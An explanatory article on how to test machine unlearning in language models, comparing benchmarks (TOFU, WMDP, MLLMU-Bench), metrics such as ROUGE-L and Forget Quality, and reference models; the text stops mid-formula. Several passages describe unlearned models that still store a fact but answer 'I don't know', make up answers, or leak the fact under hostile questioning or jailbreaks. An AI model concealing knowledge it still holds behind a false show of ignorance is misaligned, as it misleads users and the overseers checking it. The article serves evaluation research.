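# Telling Ignorance from Degraded Output in Tests of Machine Unlearning

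## Why a wrong answer does not show that a fact is gone

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Most current work concerns large language models, which pick up facts while learning to predict the next word in enormous collections of text. Retraining without the unwanted text would remove the knowledge cleanly, but it takes too much computation to do for individual requests. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) put the original training of Llama2-7b, a small model from Meta, at more than 184,000 hours of processor time. Their attempt to remove the Harry Potter novels from it took about one hour.

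*Unlearning in LLMs*, a survey by Lizzo and Heck (2026), traces the demand for unlearning to privacy law, copyright disputes and security, among other things. European data-protection law lets people demand the erasure of their data, and a model may have memorised some of it. Publishers object to models that can recite their books. A developer worried about weapons would like a model to have no dangerous knowledge to reveal, even if a user gets past its refusals.

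An unlearning experiment needs two bodies of material: a forget set, whose knowledge is supposed to go, and a retain set, whose knowledge must survive. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, write the common training objective as a sum:

total loss = forgetting loss on the forget set + λ × retention loss on the retain set

Training minimizes the total loss. The retention loss is typically the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model predicts the retain set well, and λ sets its weight. The forgetting loss varies from method to method. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that many of these losses make the right answer less probable without specifying what should replace it. The model will still output something when a tester asks, and the usual test checks only that the output is wrong.

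Three benchmarks supply most of the questions. The first, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4 to write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each on topics such as birthplace, genre and awards. A researcher trains a model on all the profiles, then tries to make it unlearn the facts about 2, 10 or 20 authors and keep the rest. Because the people do not exist, that training is the only possible source of the facts.

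*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts roughly 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly, so random guessing would average 25%. A separate exam tests how much general knowledge the model has kept.

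*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning with pictures as well as text. The benchmark has profiles of 500 fictitious people with computer-generated faces, plus 153 real celebrities to check whether the model retains knowledge it should keep. Each profile comes with 14 questions, half with the picture and half in text alone. The model must forget 5%, 10% or 15% of the fictitious people.

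### What each method leaves behind

Gradient ascent, the oldest approach, reverses the sign of the ordinary training step on the forget set, so each update pushes the model away from the right answer. The method has no natural stopping point, because the loss grows without limit as the answer's probability nears zero. It can also suppress the wrong knowledge. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of a sentence in which Harry Potter introduces himself with "My name is". Penalising the model for predicting "Harry" there removes little of what it knows about the novels but does considerable damage to its understanding of the words "my name is".

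Models damaged by unlearning typically repeat themselves. The gradient-ascent model in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) repeated the word "always" when asked what comes next in the career of Raven Marais, an author in the TOFU dataset. It did the same when asked about authors it should have remembered and about general facts. Maini and colleagues put the same question to a model trained with a gentler variant, which also tries to preserve predictions on the retain set. That model wrote half a sentence and then "running running running".

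*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO to reduce the damage done by gradient ascent. Preference training normally shows a model pairs of replies, one better and one worse. NPO keeps only the worse one, which here is the answer to be forgotten. If r is the probability the model now gives that answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning, the loss is (2/β) × log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive setting. Differentiating the loss shows that the push against the answer is proportional to 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This factor equals 1 at the start, when r = 1, so NPO begins like gradient ascent, but it becomes milder because the factor falls towards zero as r shrinks. This slows the damage but does not rule it out. When Gu and colleagues asked an NPO model about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew over heart risks, it still returned abnormal repeated tokens (the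 word-pieces in which a model reads and writes).

RMU, which Li and colleagues built alongside WMDP, works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Training pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a random direction on forget-set text and keeps them close to their old values on harmless text. The post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes the effect as flooding the model with "junk" whenever the hazardous topic comes up, which makes its output incoherent. But the output is not always incoherent. When Gu and colleagues asked an RMU model about Vioxx, it gave a fluent but made-up description.

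Another family of methods trains the reply directly. Maini and colleagues paired each forget-set question with one of a hundred ways of declining, such as "I'm drawing a blank on that one", and trained the model on those pairs together with the retain set. The result is abstention, meaning any answer that declines to give the fact. The loss rewards the wording of a refusal and has no separate term for whether the model still holds the fact, so the fact may survive largely intact.

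Finally, substitution trains the model to give a different answer in place of the fact. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the Potter books, each with a generic replacement, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They ran the original model on the rewritten passages, noted which words it predicted, and trained it to predict those words on the real passages. They also trained a copy further on the books and lowered the score of any word that the copy scored higher than the original did, since the rise suggested that the word came from Potter lore. When asked who Harry Potter is, the finished model described "a British actor, writer, and director", a false answer given with no sign of uncertainty. Researchers disagree about whether such an invented answer is acceptable, and Gu and colleagues hold that it misleads users more than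 open uncertainty would.

### One question, five replies

Suppose a model has learned that Maren Oskvold, an invented novelist, was born in Visby. A tester applies unlearning, asks the model where Oskvold comes from, and compares its response with the reference answer, the single word "Visby".

A common way to score the reply is ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. The recall form used in TOFU takes the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the reply and the reference, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference. A score of 1 means the reply contains every word of the reference in order, and 0 means it contains none of them. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports ROUGE-L for TOFU, and *Confess What You Know* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a lower score on the forget set means better forgetting.

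| Reply | What lies behind it | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | The fact is gone, and the model admits it | 0 |
| "always always always" | The model is broken | 0 |
| "I don't know." | The model still holds "Visby" but has learned to decline | 0 |
| "Graz", and on another try "Cork" | The model is making up a town | 0 |
| "Turku", on every try | Training put a false town in place of the true one | 0 |

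All five count as perfect forgetting, but they come from different conditions. Genuine ignorance means that no test draws the fact out of the model better than it does from a reference model, which is trained without the forget set. Suppression means that the model still stores the fact but does not give it in ordinary answers. Collapse is damage that makes a model fail on material it should have kept, or produce meaningless text. Confabulation is a fluent, specific answer that nothing the model has learned supports.

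Two of the replies in the table are "I don't know", one honest and one false. Because the text is identical, no scoring method can tell them apart, and the evidence has to come from another kind of question, the inside of the model, or further training. "Graz" and "Turku" pose a milder version of the same problem, because a single question cannot show which wrong town the model made up for that one reply and which it would give consistently. Repeating the question doesn't help if the tester always takes the model's most probable words, as TOFU does, because a made-up answer will then also repeat exactly. To see the difference, the tester has to reword the question or allow some randomness in how the model picks its words.

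Neither wrong town shows whether the model still stores "Visby". A model can make up a birthplace because it doesn't have the true one, or because unlearning has suppressed the true one just enough to keep it out of the answer. The overlap score measures only what the model outputs, which can differ from what it stores.

ROUGE-L is erratic even there. TOFU's real answers are full sentences, so suppose the reference is "Maren Oskvold was born in Visby". A model that replies "Maren Oskvold was born in Turku" scores 0.83 because it matches five of the six words, which looks like a failure to forget. If the model replies only "Visby", it reveals the fact but scores 0.17. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) documents the first error in real TOFU outputs, where false answers that use the reference's phrasing score high. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) compared ROUGE-L with human judgments on 360 queries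 and found that they matched poorly.

A score of zero is suspicious for another reason. Maini and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on their questions before training it on any of the authors, and it scored 0.364; after training it scored 0.985. A model that doesn't know the answers still gets about a third of the points because its guesses share ordinary English words with the true answers. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) uses this to detect degraded output. With 5% or 10% of the authors to forget, several standard methods scored far below a model retrained without them, a sign that they were mostly producing nonsense. The gradient-ascent model that endlessly repeated "always" scored 0.00.

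*Unlearning That Lasts* proposes grading answers with a second language model that reads them for meaning, and its grades agreed almost perfectly with people's. This solves the problem with phrasing, but it would not separate the five replies about Oskvold, because none of them contains the fact. Liu and colleagues have GPT-4o grade answers for factual accuracy from 1 to 10, and a nonsensical answer and an inaccurate one both earn a 1. Multiple-choice scores have a similar problem. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge, but a model that can no longer follow the question will also score near 25%. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that low scores on a forget set do not distinguish between real forgetting, blanket refusal, guessing and breakdown.

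### Three meanings of success

Such scores have stayed in use partly because people want different things from unlearning, and a wrong answer looks like progress towards all of them.

Maini and colleagues want a model that nobody can tell apart from one trained only on the retain set. This is the natural aim for privacy, where the person making the request wants the model to be as if it had never been trained on the data. Li and colleagues focus on whether an attacker can extract the fact. For them, an unlearned model should be safe even after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round its refusals) because it no longer contains the knowledge. Gu and colleagues want the model to acknowledge that it lacks the knowledge, and to keep doing so when the user asks again. Chen and colleagues call their version of this "honest ignorance", and require the model to decline questions about the forget set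 while answering all others as before.

A model that never met a fact cannot leak it, but an unlearned model can score well on the statistic researchers use to measure resemblance to such a model and still leak. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested unlearned models on TOFU that scored above 0.91 out of 1 for resemblance to a never-trained model. Under hostile questioning, between 72.8% and 84.3% of their replies counted as leaks, against 87.5% for a model with no protection. The exact rates are doubtful because the threshold for a leak was low and the automatic judge agreed with a human check in only seven cases out of ten, but these problems less easily explain why the rates were so close to the unprotected model's.

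An unlearned model can't always both resemble a model that never saw the data and admit ignorance. A model that has never heard of the novelist Maren Oskvold may well guess a town, and an unlearned model that faithfully imitates it would guess too. Training the unlearned model to say "I don't know" makes it more honest but less like the model it is meant to match. If it then declines to answer about Oskvold but guesses freely about every other unknown novelist, the refusal could reveal that a developer removed her data.

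A model can also decline questions it could still answer, or fail to decline them after the knowledge has been removed. Chen and colleagues describe refusal-trained models that decline an open question and then pick the right answer from a list. Gu and colleagues found that methods that scramble activations, such as RMU, did best among those they compared at removing the hazardous biology while keeping the model useful. Yet the RMU model declined 1.36% of the forgotten questions when asked them in open form, slightly fewer than the 1.85% that the original model declined.

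## What a model that never learned the fact would do

A model that never learned a fact still outputs something when a tester asks for it. The surest way to find out what it outputs is to train a reference model in the same way as the original model, but without the forget set. The reference model and the unlearned model then answer the same questions, and unlearning succeeds to the extent that the two behave alike. If the reference model invents a birthplace for Maren Oskvold, it doesn't count as a failure when the unlearned model invents one too.

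Such inventions are common. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) examined a TOFU reference model's answers about authors who were not in its training data. The answers' average word overlap with the true answers was 0.41, so a score of zero would be suspicious here too. GPT-4o judged the answers to 74% of the questions to be hallucinations, meaning plausible but false output. In the dataset, the father of an author called Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. The reference model answered that her father was a renowned makeup artist and her mother a research scientist.

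Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define unlearning formally in *Position*. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models trained without the forget set. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays within a chosen tolerance. Estimating such a distribution requires many models. The guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies, which Maini and colleagues consider infeasible for language models. Their alternative, Forget Quality, uses only one reference model and tests for differences across many questions.

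### How Forget Quality works

The calculation starts with a score for each question. GPT-4 rewords the true answer and also writes five false answers that keep its general template. For a question about the genre of an author called Carmen Montenegro, the true answer is historical fiction and one false answer is romance. The rewording is there because training raises the probability of the exact sentence the model trained on, which would exaggerate how well it knows the fact. The score is then:

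truth ratio = average probability of the five false answers ÷ probability of the reworded true answer

Long answers are less probable than short ones simply because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To correct for this, Maini and colleagues take the nth root of each answer's probability, where n is the number of tokens in it.

Say a model that has learned about Oskvold gives the reworded true answer a corrected probability of 0.50 and the five false ones an average of 0.10. Its truth ratio is 0.2. The reference model might give 0.20 to both, for a ratio of 1. Its ratio won't be 1 for every question, because a Scandinavian surname makes Visby a better guess than Nairobi even for a model that wasn't trained on any text about her. The test therefore compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's rather than with a fixed number.

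Each model now has one ratio per question. With five questions, the unlearned model might score 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, and the reference model 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two sets of numbers, works with the share of each set that lies at or below a given value:

| Truth ratio at or below | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
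| Unlearned model | 40% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Reference model | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Gap | 40 points | 60 points | 20 points | 20 points | 0 points |

The test keeps only the largest gap, D, which is 0.6 here. It then converts D into a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. When both models answer the same number of questions n, the formula that Maini and colleagues give reduces to

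p ≈ 2 × exp(−n × D²)

With n = 5 and D = 0.6, p is about 0.33, so a gap this wide would occur by chance about a third of the time. With n = 40 and the same gap, p falls to about one in a million.

Forget Quality is this p-value. Maini and colleagues interpret a high value as strong forgetting and a low value as a sign that the unlearned model still differs from the reference. The customary threshold is 0.05.

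### Why a high score is weak evidence

A high p-value means that the test found no difference, and a test with few questions can easily miss one. TOFU's smallest task removes two authors, which leaves 40 questions. By the formula, the gap has to exceed 0.30 before p drops below 0.05. An unlearned model could match the reference exactly on 28 questions, keep the other 12 facts in full, and still pass. All 12 could be about the same author, in which case the model would have forgotten only 8 of that author's 20 facts. On the largest task, with 400 questions, the gap only has to exceed 0.096, and a model that kept more than 38 facts could fail.

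Despite this, researchers often treat a higher p-value as a better score. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reports a Forget Quality of 0.99 on the 40-question task and describes it as close to the upper bound of 1.0. But when two sets of numbers come from the same distribution, p-values are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, so 0.99 is no better than 0.5. On 40 questions, 0.99 corresponds to a gap of about four questions, so a model that had kept four facts could get the same score. (The four-question figure comes from the full calculation, because the short formula above is accurate only for small p-values.)

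Maini and colleagues also ran the test on models whose state they knew. They compared each with a reference model on the questions about the missing authors:

| Model compared with the reference | p, 400 questions | p, 200 questions | p, 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the authors, no unlearning | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0005 |
| Never trained on any of the authors | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.165 |
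| Random weights | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0005 |

In the top row, the test works as intended, though far less decisively with 40 questions than with 400. The model in the middle row has learned nothing about the authors, and Maini and colleagues describe it as indistinguishable from the reference. Yet its p-value falls below 0.05 on both larger tasks, probably because the reference model, unlike this one, was trained on TOFU's style of question. In the bottom row, a model with random weights is about as far from the reference as the model that has learned everything. The test measures the size of a difference but not its direction, so a low p-value doesn't show that the model still has the knowledge.

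Damage can also raise the Forget Quality score. A model that produces gibberish may give the true and false answers similarly low probabilities, and Maini and colleagues warn that its truth ratios can then match the reference model's. They therefore pair Forget Quality with a separate measure of whether the model still works.

### Substitutes for retraining

Retraining takes little compute in TOFU because the model learns about the fictitious authors in a short extra round of training, and building the reference only means repeating that round without some of them. Repeating a large model's original training would take too much compute to be practical. Yuan and colleagues add that every passage about a person is hard to find in a corpus that large, so even a retrained model might have learned the fact from a page that the search missed.

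Invented facts avoid both problems, but a model learns them late, from a single source and in one format. Maini and colleagues accept this limitation as part of their design. A real fact may appear in hundreds of documents scattered through the original training data, and a method that removes recently learned facts may not remove older ones.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made ignorant models at that earlier stage by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data filtered to remove text related to hazardous biology. Their stricter filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used a small classifier on part of the data to restore harmless documents that the keywords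 had flagged. The filtered models kept their general abilities. When the team scored each possible answer to the WMDP biology questions separately, without showing the model the list of options, the filtered models performed at chance.

The filtered models did better when they were shown the answer options, partly because some WMDP questions can be guessed from the options' wording. They got more questions right than models that had been trained on the hazardous text and then put through circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on a chosen topic. Ranking the models by lowest accuracy would therefore have wrongly put the circuit-broken models ahead of those never trained on the material.

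O'Brien and colleagues released the models partly as a test-bed for unlearning. A researcher can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and check how closely the result matches a filtered one. The comparison is imperfect because the filters deliberately removed too much, including harmless biology, and the filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once to make up the volume. The filtered models are more useful as examples of ignorance of a topic than as a reference for the removal of one particular set of documents.

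Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, avoid retraining by using the model from before it was trained on the forget set as the reference. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, of which Meta's Llama-3 8B answered 65.8% correctly. They then had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages full of false claims, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, and trained the model on them. Accuracy fell to between 44% and 61%. To the researchers' surprise, it fell further when the passages contained more unrelated true material. Finally, they applied unlearning to the false passages and checked whether the original answers came back.

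This design has an advantage over TOFU. A TOFU reference model's guess about a missing author is arbitrary, so an unlearned model can only resemble it statistically. In RESTOR, the tester knows which answer the model should return to on each question. The results below come from one version of the experiment and cover the questions that the original model got right and the corrupted model got wrong:

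| Method | True answer returned | New wrong answer | False answer stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| KL divergence | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

The KL method trains the model to make its predictions on the forget set as different as possible from its earlier ones. An ordinary unlearning test would check only whether the false answer was gone, and by that standard the three methods perform similarly, scoring 94%, 89% and 88%. But only NPO mostly undid the effect of the false documents. Gradient ascent usually replaced one wrong answer with another, and it also spoiled 32% of the answers that the corruption had left intact, compared with 4% for NPO.

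Even NPO did best with facts that the original model knew well, such as citizenship, and it seldom restored causes of death or awards. In a test with messier corruption, Rezaei and colleagues swapped the names of five of the famous people into unrelated encyclopedia passages. Accuracy on those five fell from 67% to 31%, and no method, including NPO, brought it above 33%. The main experiment may also overstate how well NPO works, because the researchers confined the corruption and the unlearning to the same small set of added parameters. RESTOR can only test cases where the model knew a true answer before it learned the false one. If the only source of a fact about Oskvold is removed, the model has no earlier answer to recover.

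### Grading the metrics themselves

Researchers can also check an unlearning metric by running it on models known to have or lack the facts. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, trained 30 small models on facts about 20 TOFU authors, presented variously as biographies, questions and paraphrases. They trained another 30 on similar material without those facts. They then ran 12 metrics on all 60 models and gave each metric a faithfulness score, the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. A metric no better than chance would get 0.5, and a perfect metric would get 1.

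They also checked whether a metric's verdict holds up, using roughly 400 models that had been through unlearning. They dropped any that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness, as well as any that the metric itself still counted as having the knowledge. The rest, along with a reference model, trained briefly on the forget set again. A metric scores 1 on this check if the unlearned models regain the knowledge no faster than the reference model acquires it, and less if they regain it faster, since that suggests the knowledge was still there when the metric declared it gone. A similar check compressed the models by storing their parameters less precisely. The overall score combines all three results:

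| Metric | Faithfulness | Holds up under retraining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (loss) | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength, which ranked best overall, measures how much of the true answer a tester has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If the answer is "Maren Oskvold was born in Visby", a model that needs only the first two of the six words scores 1 − 2/6, or 0.67, and one that needs the first five scores 0.17. Exact memorization counts how many words of the answer the model predicts correctly when given the true words before each one. Membership inference uses the model's predictions to estimate whether a text was in its training data.

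Dorna and colleagues single out the top two as particularly reliable. The truth ratio was the best at separating models that had learned the facts from models that had not, while ROUGE, the most familiar metric, was among the weakest. But the truth ratio often passed unlearned models that quickly regained the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues graded the ratio without the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that turns it into Forget Quality, so their results do not include the additional problem with small question sets.

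These grades come from one dataset and a model of only a billion parameters. The faithfulness score also covers only the easier half of the problem, which is separating models that learned the facts from models that didn't. None of the 60 models had been through unlearning, and none was damaged or trained not to output the facts. A metric could separate the two groups perfectly and still mistake suppression for ignorance, so the retraining column is more relevant to a tester who suspects suppression.

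Dorna and colleagues compared unlearning methods using a combined memorization score, where a higher score means less knowledge. The reference model scored 0.31. A gradient-ascent variant that also trains on the retain set scored 0.97, which indicates much less knowledge but is far from how an ignorant model behaves. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, came closest to the reference at 0.32. It also ranked first when the researchers included privacy and usefulness, although they caution that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

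### Is an invented answer acceptable?

The reference model shows how an ignorant model behaves, but many researchers dislike that behavior. If the reference model makes up three of every four answers, an unlearned model that matches it will do the same, and users will get confident falsehoods about the people whose data the developer agreed to delete.

Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, do not count false answers after unlearning as a failure, because the reference model also gives false answers. They point out that the habit of inventing answers may come from the earlier training rather than the unlearning. Yoon and colleagues agree that invention is an expected result of removing evidence. They argue that a deletion request concerns the influence of certain data and does not guarantee that the model will be accurate.

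The best argument for matching a model that never saw the data is that nobody has to choose the target. How that model would behave is a matter of fact, even if it is expensive to find out. Once a developer asks for better behavior than that, someone has to decide which questions the model should decline and how firmly, and the result no longer shows whether the data's influence is gone. The same reasoning counts against developers who want the model to withhold the fact altogether. Yoon and colleagues hold that a correctly unlearned model should still give the fact if the retain set also contains it, say in a newspaper article that nobody asked to delete.

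Gu and colleagues take the opposite view. They want a model to admit its ignorance and keep to that admission, and they count a made-up answer as dishonest even if a reference model would have made one up too. Their standard concerns the reader, who can't see the reference model and has no way to know that the answer is a guess.

Yuan and colleagues' case seems stronger to me because they argue from privacy, as the defenders of invention do.

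After someone asks a developer to delete their data, the model may give strangers false information about them. Those strangers may believe and repeat it, and the person can correct it only by publishing the facts they wanted removed. Yuan and colleagues add that outsiders couldn't tell whether a false answer came from the unlearning or from the model's ordinary unreliability, which could lead to lawsuits. They recommend that an unlearned model either avoid producing anything relevant or give answers that plainly show ignorance.

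One method instead uses a model with random weights as the reference. This model has no data to leak, and it spreads its guesses evenly over every possible next word, so the training target is easy to define. But it has learned nothing about language or Oskvold, so training toward it moves the unlearned model away from anything that training without the forget set would produce.

Yoon and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several goals. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for attempts to match a retrained model, and use terms such as suppression, editing or alignment for the rest. By that standard, WMDP measures suppression, because it has no defined set of training documents to delete. They also want anyone who claims to have removed the influence of data to name the reference model and say how they made it. Ideally, it is the same model retrained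 with the same settings. Otherwise, it could be a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint saved before training on the forget set began, provided the researchers state what the substitute does and doesn't approximate.

They illustrate the need with a model that has trained, without permission, on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems. After unlearning, it refuses every problem in that collection but still solves new ones with the skill it gained. The model would pass a test that used only the forgotten problems. Only a comparison with a model that never trained on the solutions could show how much of the skill came from them, and whether unlearning should have removed it too.

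Naming the reference is compatible with keeping the other terms, and it also suggests a way to achieve both removal and honesty. Cai and colleagues propose reducing invented answers before unlearning begins. If a developer trains the original model to admit ignorance about anyone it hasn't learned about, a reference model built the same way will admit ignorance about Oskvold, and so will an unlearned model that matches it. The admission would then reveal nothing about a deletion, since the model would respond the same way about every novelist it had never learned about.

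## Checking that the model still works

If unlearning has broken a model, comparing it with a reference model is of little use, because the broken model fails every question, including the ones it should fail.

Two replies in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* show how far the usual scores can mislead. Both come from a small Llama model trained to forget 10% of the TOFU authors. One reply is to a question about what Takashi Nakamura's parents did for a living (his father was a mechanic and his mother a florist), and the other is to a question about which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. A lower score is supposed to mean better forgetting on all three measures below. The inverted truth ratio is 1 minus the truth ratio, with negative values set to 0.

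| Model and reply | Probability of true answer | ROUGE-L | Inverted truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning, about Hsiao | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| NPO, about Hsiao: "She mainly writes in English." | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Gradient ascent, about Nakamura: "always always always" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

English is the right answer, so the NPO model revealed the fact even though its scores suggested that it had mostly forgotten it. The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, so making one sentence less likely makes others more likely. The paper argues that most of this increase goes to rewordings of the original. The gradient-ascent model got a perfect result with an unusable reply. To catch both errors, the paper uses a second language model to give each reply two ratings from 0 to 5, one for how natural it sounds and one for how much its content differs from the original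 answer.

When unlearning damages a model broadly, a tester can detect the damage by asking about almost any topic other than the removed one. The standard checks are accuracy on the retain set and on a broad exam such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of school and university subjects. But unlearning can also cause damage that appears only when the removed topic comes up, and these checks detect very little of it.

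### Damage confined to one topic

In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, after RMU had removed hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.5%. Its score on MT-Bench, where a judging model grades replies to open-ended requests out of 10, fell from 7.3 to 7.2. They also had the original and RMU models write about the removed subjects and measured the text's perplexity, which is higher when another language model predicts the text less well. A perplexity of 6 means that the other model's uncertainty about each next token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among six equally likely tokens. The original model's text scored 6.0 and the RMU model's scored 24.8.

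A user asking harmless questions near the removed topic could run into the same damage. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, call such failures "knowledge holes". To count as one, a question has to make sense, the original model must answer it well and the unlearned model badly, and the forget set must not contain the answer. The team took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions around them. They also trained another model to search for questions that the unlearned model would answer as badly as possible. For RMU, the results were:

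| Test | Before unlearning | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| ARC-easy (school science) | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.26 | 6.96 |
| Harmless questions near the topic, out of 10 | 7.85 | 4.50 |
| Questions found by the search, out of 10 | 7.75 | 1.04 |

The RMU model got the lowest possible grade on 45.7% of its replies to harmless questions near the topic, which usually meant the reply was gibberish or unfinished. It could not coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. The figure was 98.7% for the questions that the search found, but the search kept only questions that had already produced terrible replies. That result shows that many such questions exist, but not how often an ordinary user would ask one.

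Ko and colleagues also tried to repair a model damaged by a variant of gradient ascent. Three times, they added the failed questions to the retain set and unlearned again. The share of nearby questions with the lowest grade fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, rose to 65.2%, then fell to 27.6%, and each round caused new failures elsewhere. Training the damaged model directly on the failed questions restored its replies to the nearby ones but also brought back some of the harmful content. Further training can raise all of a damaged model's scores, so a higher score on the forget set doesn't necessarily mean that a suppressed fact has resurfaced.

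To find out how far the damage spreads, a tester needs questions at increasing distances from the removed facts. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides such a set for four topics, including the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The closest questions concern the shuttle but not the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. More distant ones cover other shuttles, other accidents and eventually unrelated subjects. Some questions resemble the forget set only on the surface. One copies the form of a question about the disaster but asks how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, and another asks which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear twice.

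A model can produce broken output on questions related to a topic and still reveal the facts it was meant to forget. One RMU model replied "in the Answer Answer Answer" to a question whose answer was L. Its training data had included the word "Challenger" only in questions about the shuttle disaster, and the capitalised word alone was enough to disrupt its output. The lowercase "challenger" had no such effect. The model's score on general knowledge fell from 86% to 84%, while its score on the shuttle itself fell from 44% to zero. Questions that named the disaster recovered only 4% of those facts, but the figure rose to 80% when Peleg and colleagues added questions that referred to the disaster indirectly.

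Better training data reduced the damage but did not end it. In the following results, a small Llama model unlearned all four topics one after another, with retain questions that included the closest facts:

| Method | Gibberish on removed topics | MMLU | Accuracy on closest facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 58.0% | 44.0% |
| Gradient ascent plus retain training | 84.1% | 57.2% | 17.3% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 58.2% | 24.0% |
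| JensUn++ | 0.0% | 57.8% | 38.7% |

JensUn++, the team's own method, trains the model to give a well-formed refusal. MMLU scores barely differ across the four rows. A second model, from the company Mistral, produced gibberish 94.1% of the time after gradient ascent with retain training, yet its MMLU score rose slightly.

However, a model can lose some knowledge related to the topic without being damaged. A model trained without any text about the disaster would also have read less about the shuttle, and might not know when it first flew. Peleg and colleagues decide in advance which facts the model should retain. This is reasonable for a developer, but it doesn't establish what a reference model would know.

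### Fluency, repetition and instructions

Perplexity worked well for Zephyr-7B, but it can also fall when a model gets worse. In Gandikota and colleagues' results, RMU plainly damaged Llama3-8B, cutting its MMLU score from 62.1% to 40.1% and its MT-Bench grade from 5.6 to 3.9. Yet the perplexity of its text improved from 9.1 to 4.1. Repetition would explain this, because after "always" has appeared forty times, any language model will predict another "always" with near certainty.

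Testers therefore need a separate measure of repetition. Peleg and colleagues calculate how varied the two-word and three-word sequences are in a model's replies to 500 everyday requests, with a lower score meaning more repetition. The original Llama model scored 752, gradient ascent with retain training 722, and NPO 600. On the removed topics, however, gradient ascent produced far more gibberish than NPO. A fluency check on everyday requests can therefore favour the model whose output is more degraded on the removed topics, so testers should run it on both kinds of prompt.

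Unlearning can also damage a skill that the forget set happens to exercise. If many of the unwanted replies give step-by-step instructions, the model may lose the ability to give such instructions for anything. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this by extracting such patterns from the forget set, building harmless tasks around them, and recording how often the model refuses and how good its replies are.

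Another approach is to build the health check into the forgetting score. Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, trained models to stop presenting two contested political narratives as credible explanations. They saved a copy of each model every 10 training steps and scored the copies with the formula

score = s × (1 − g)²

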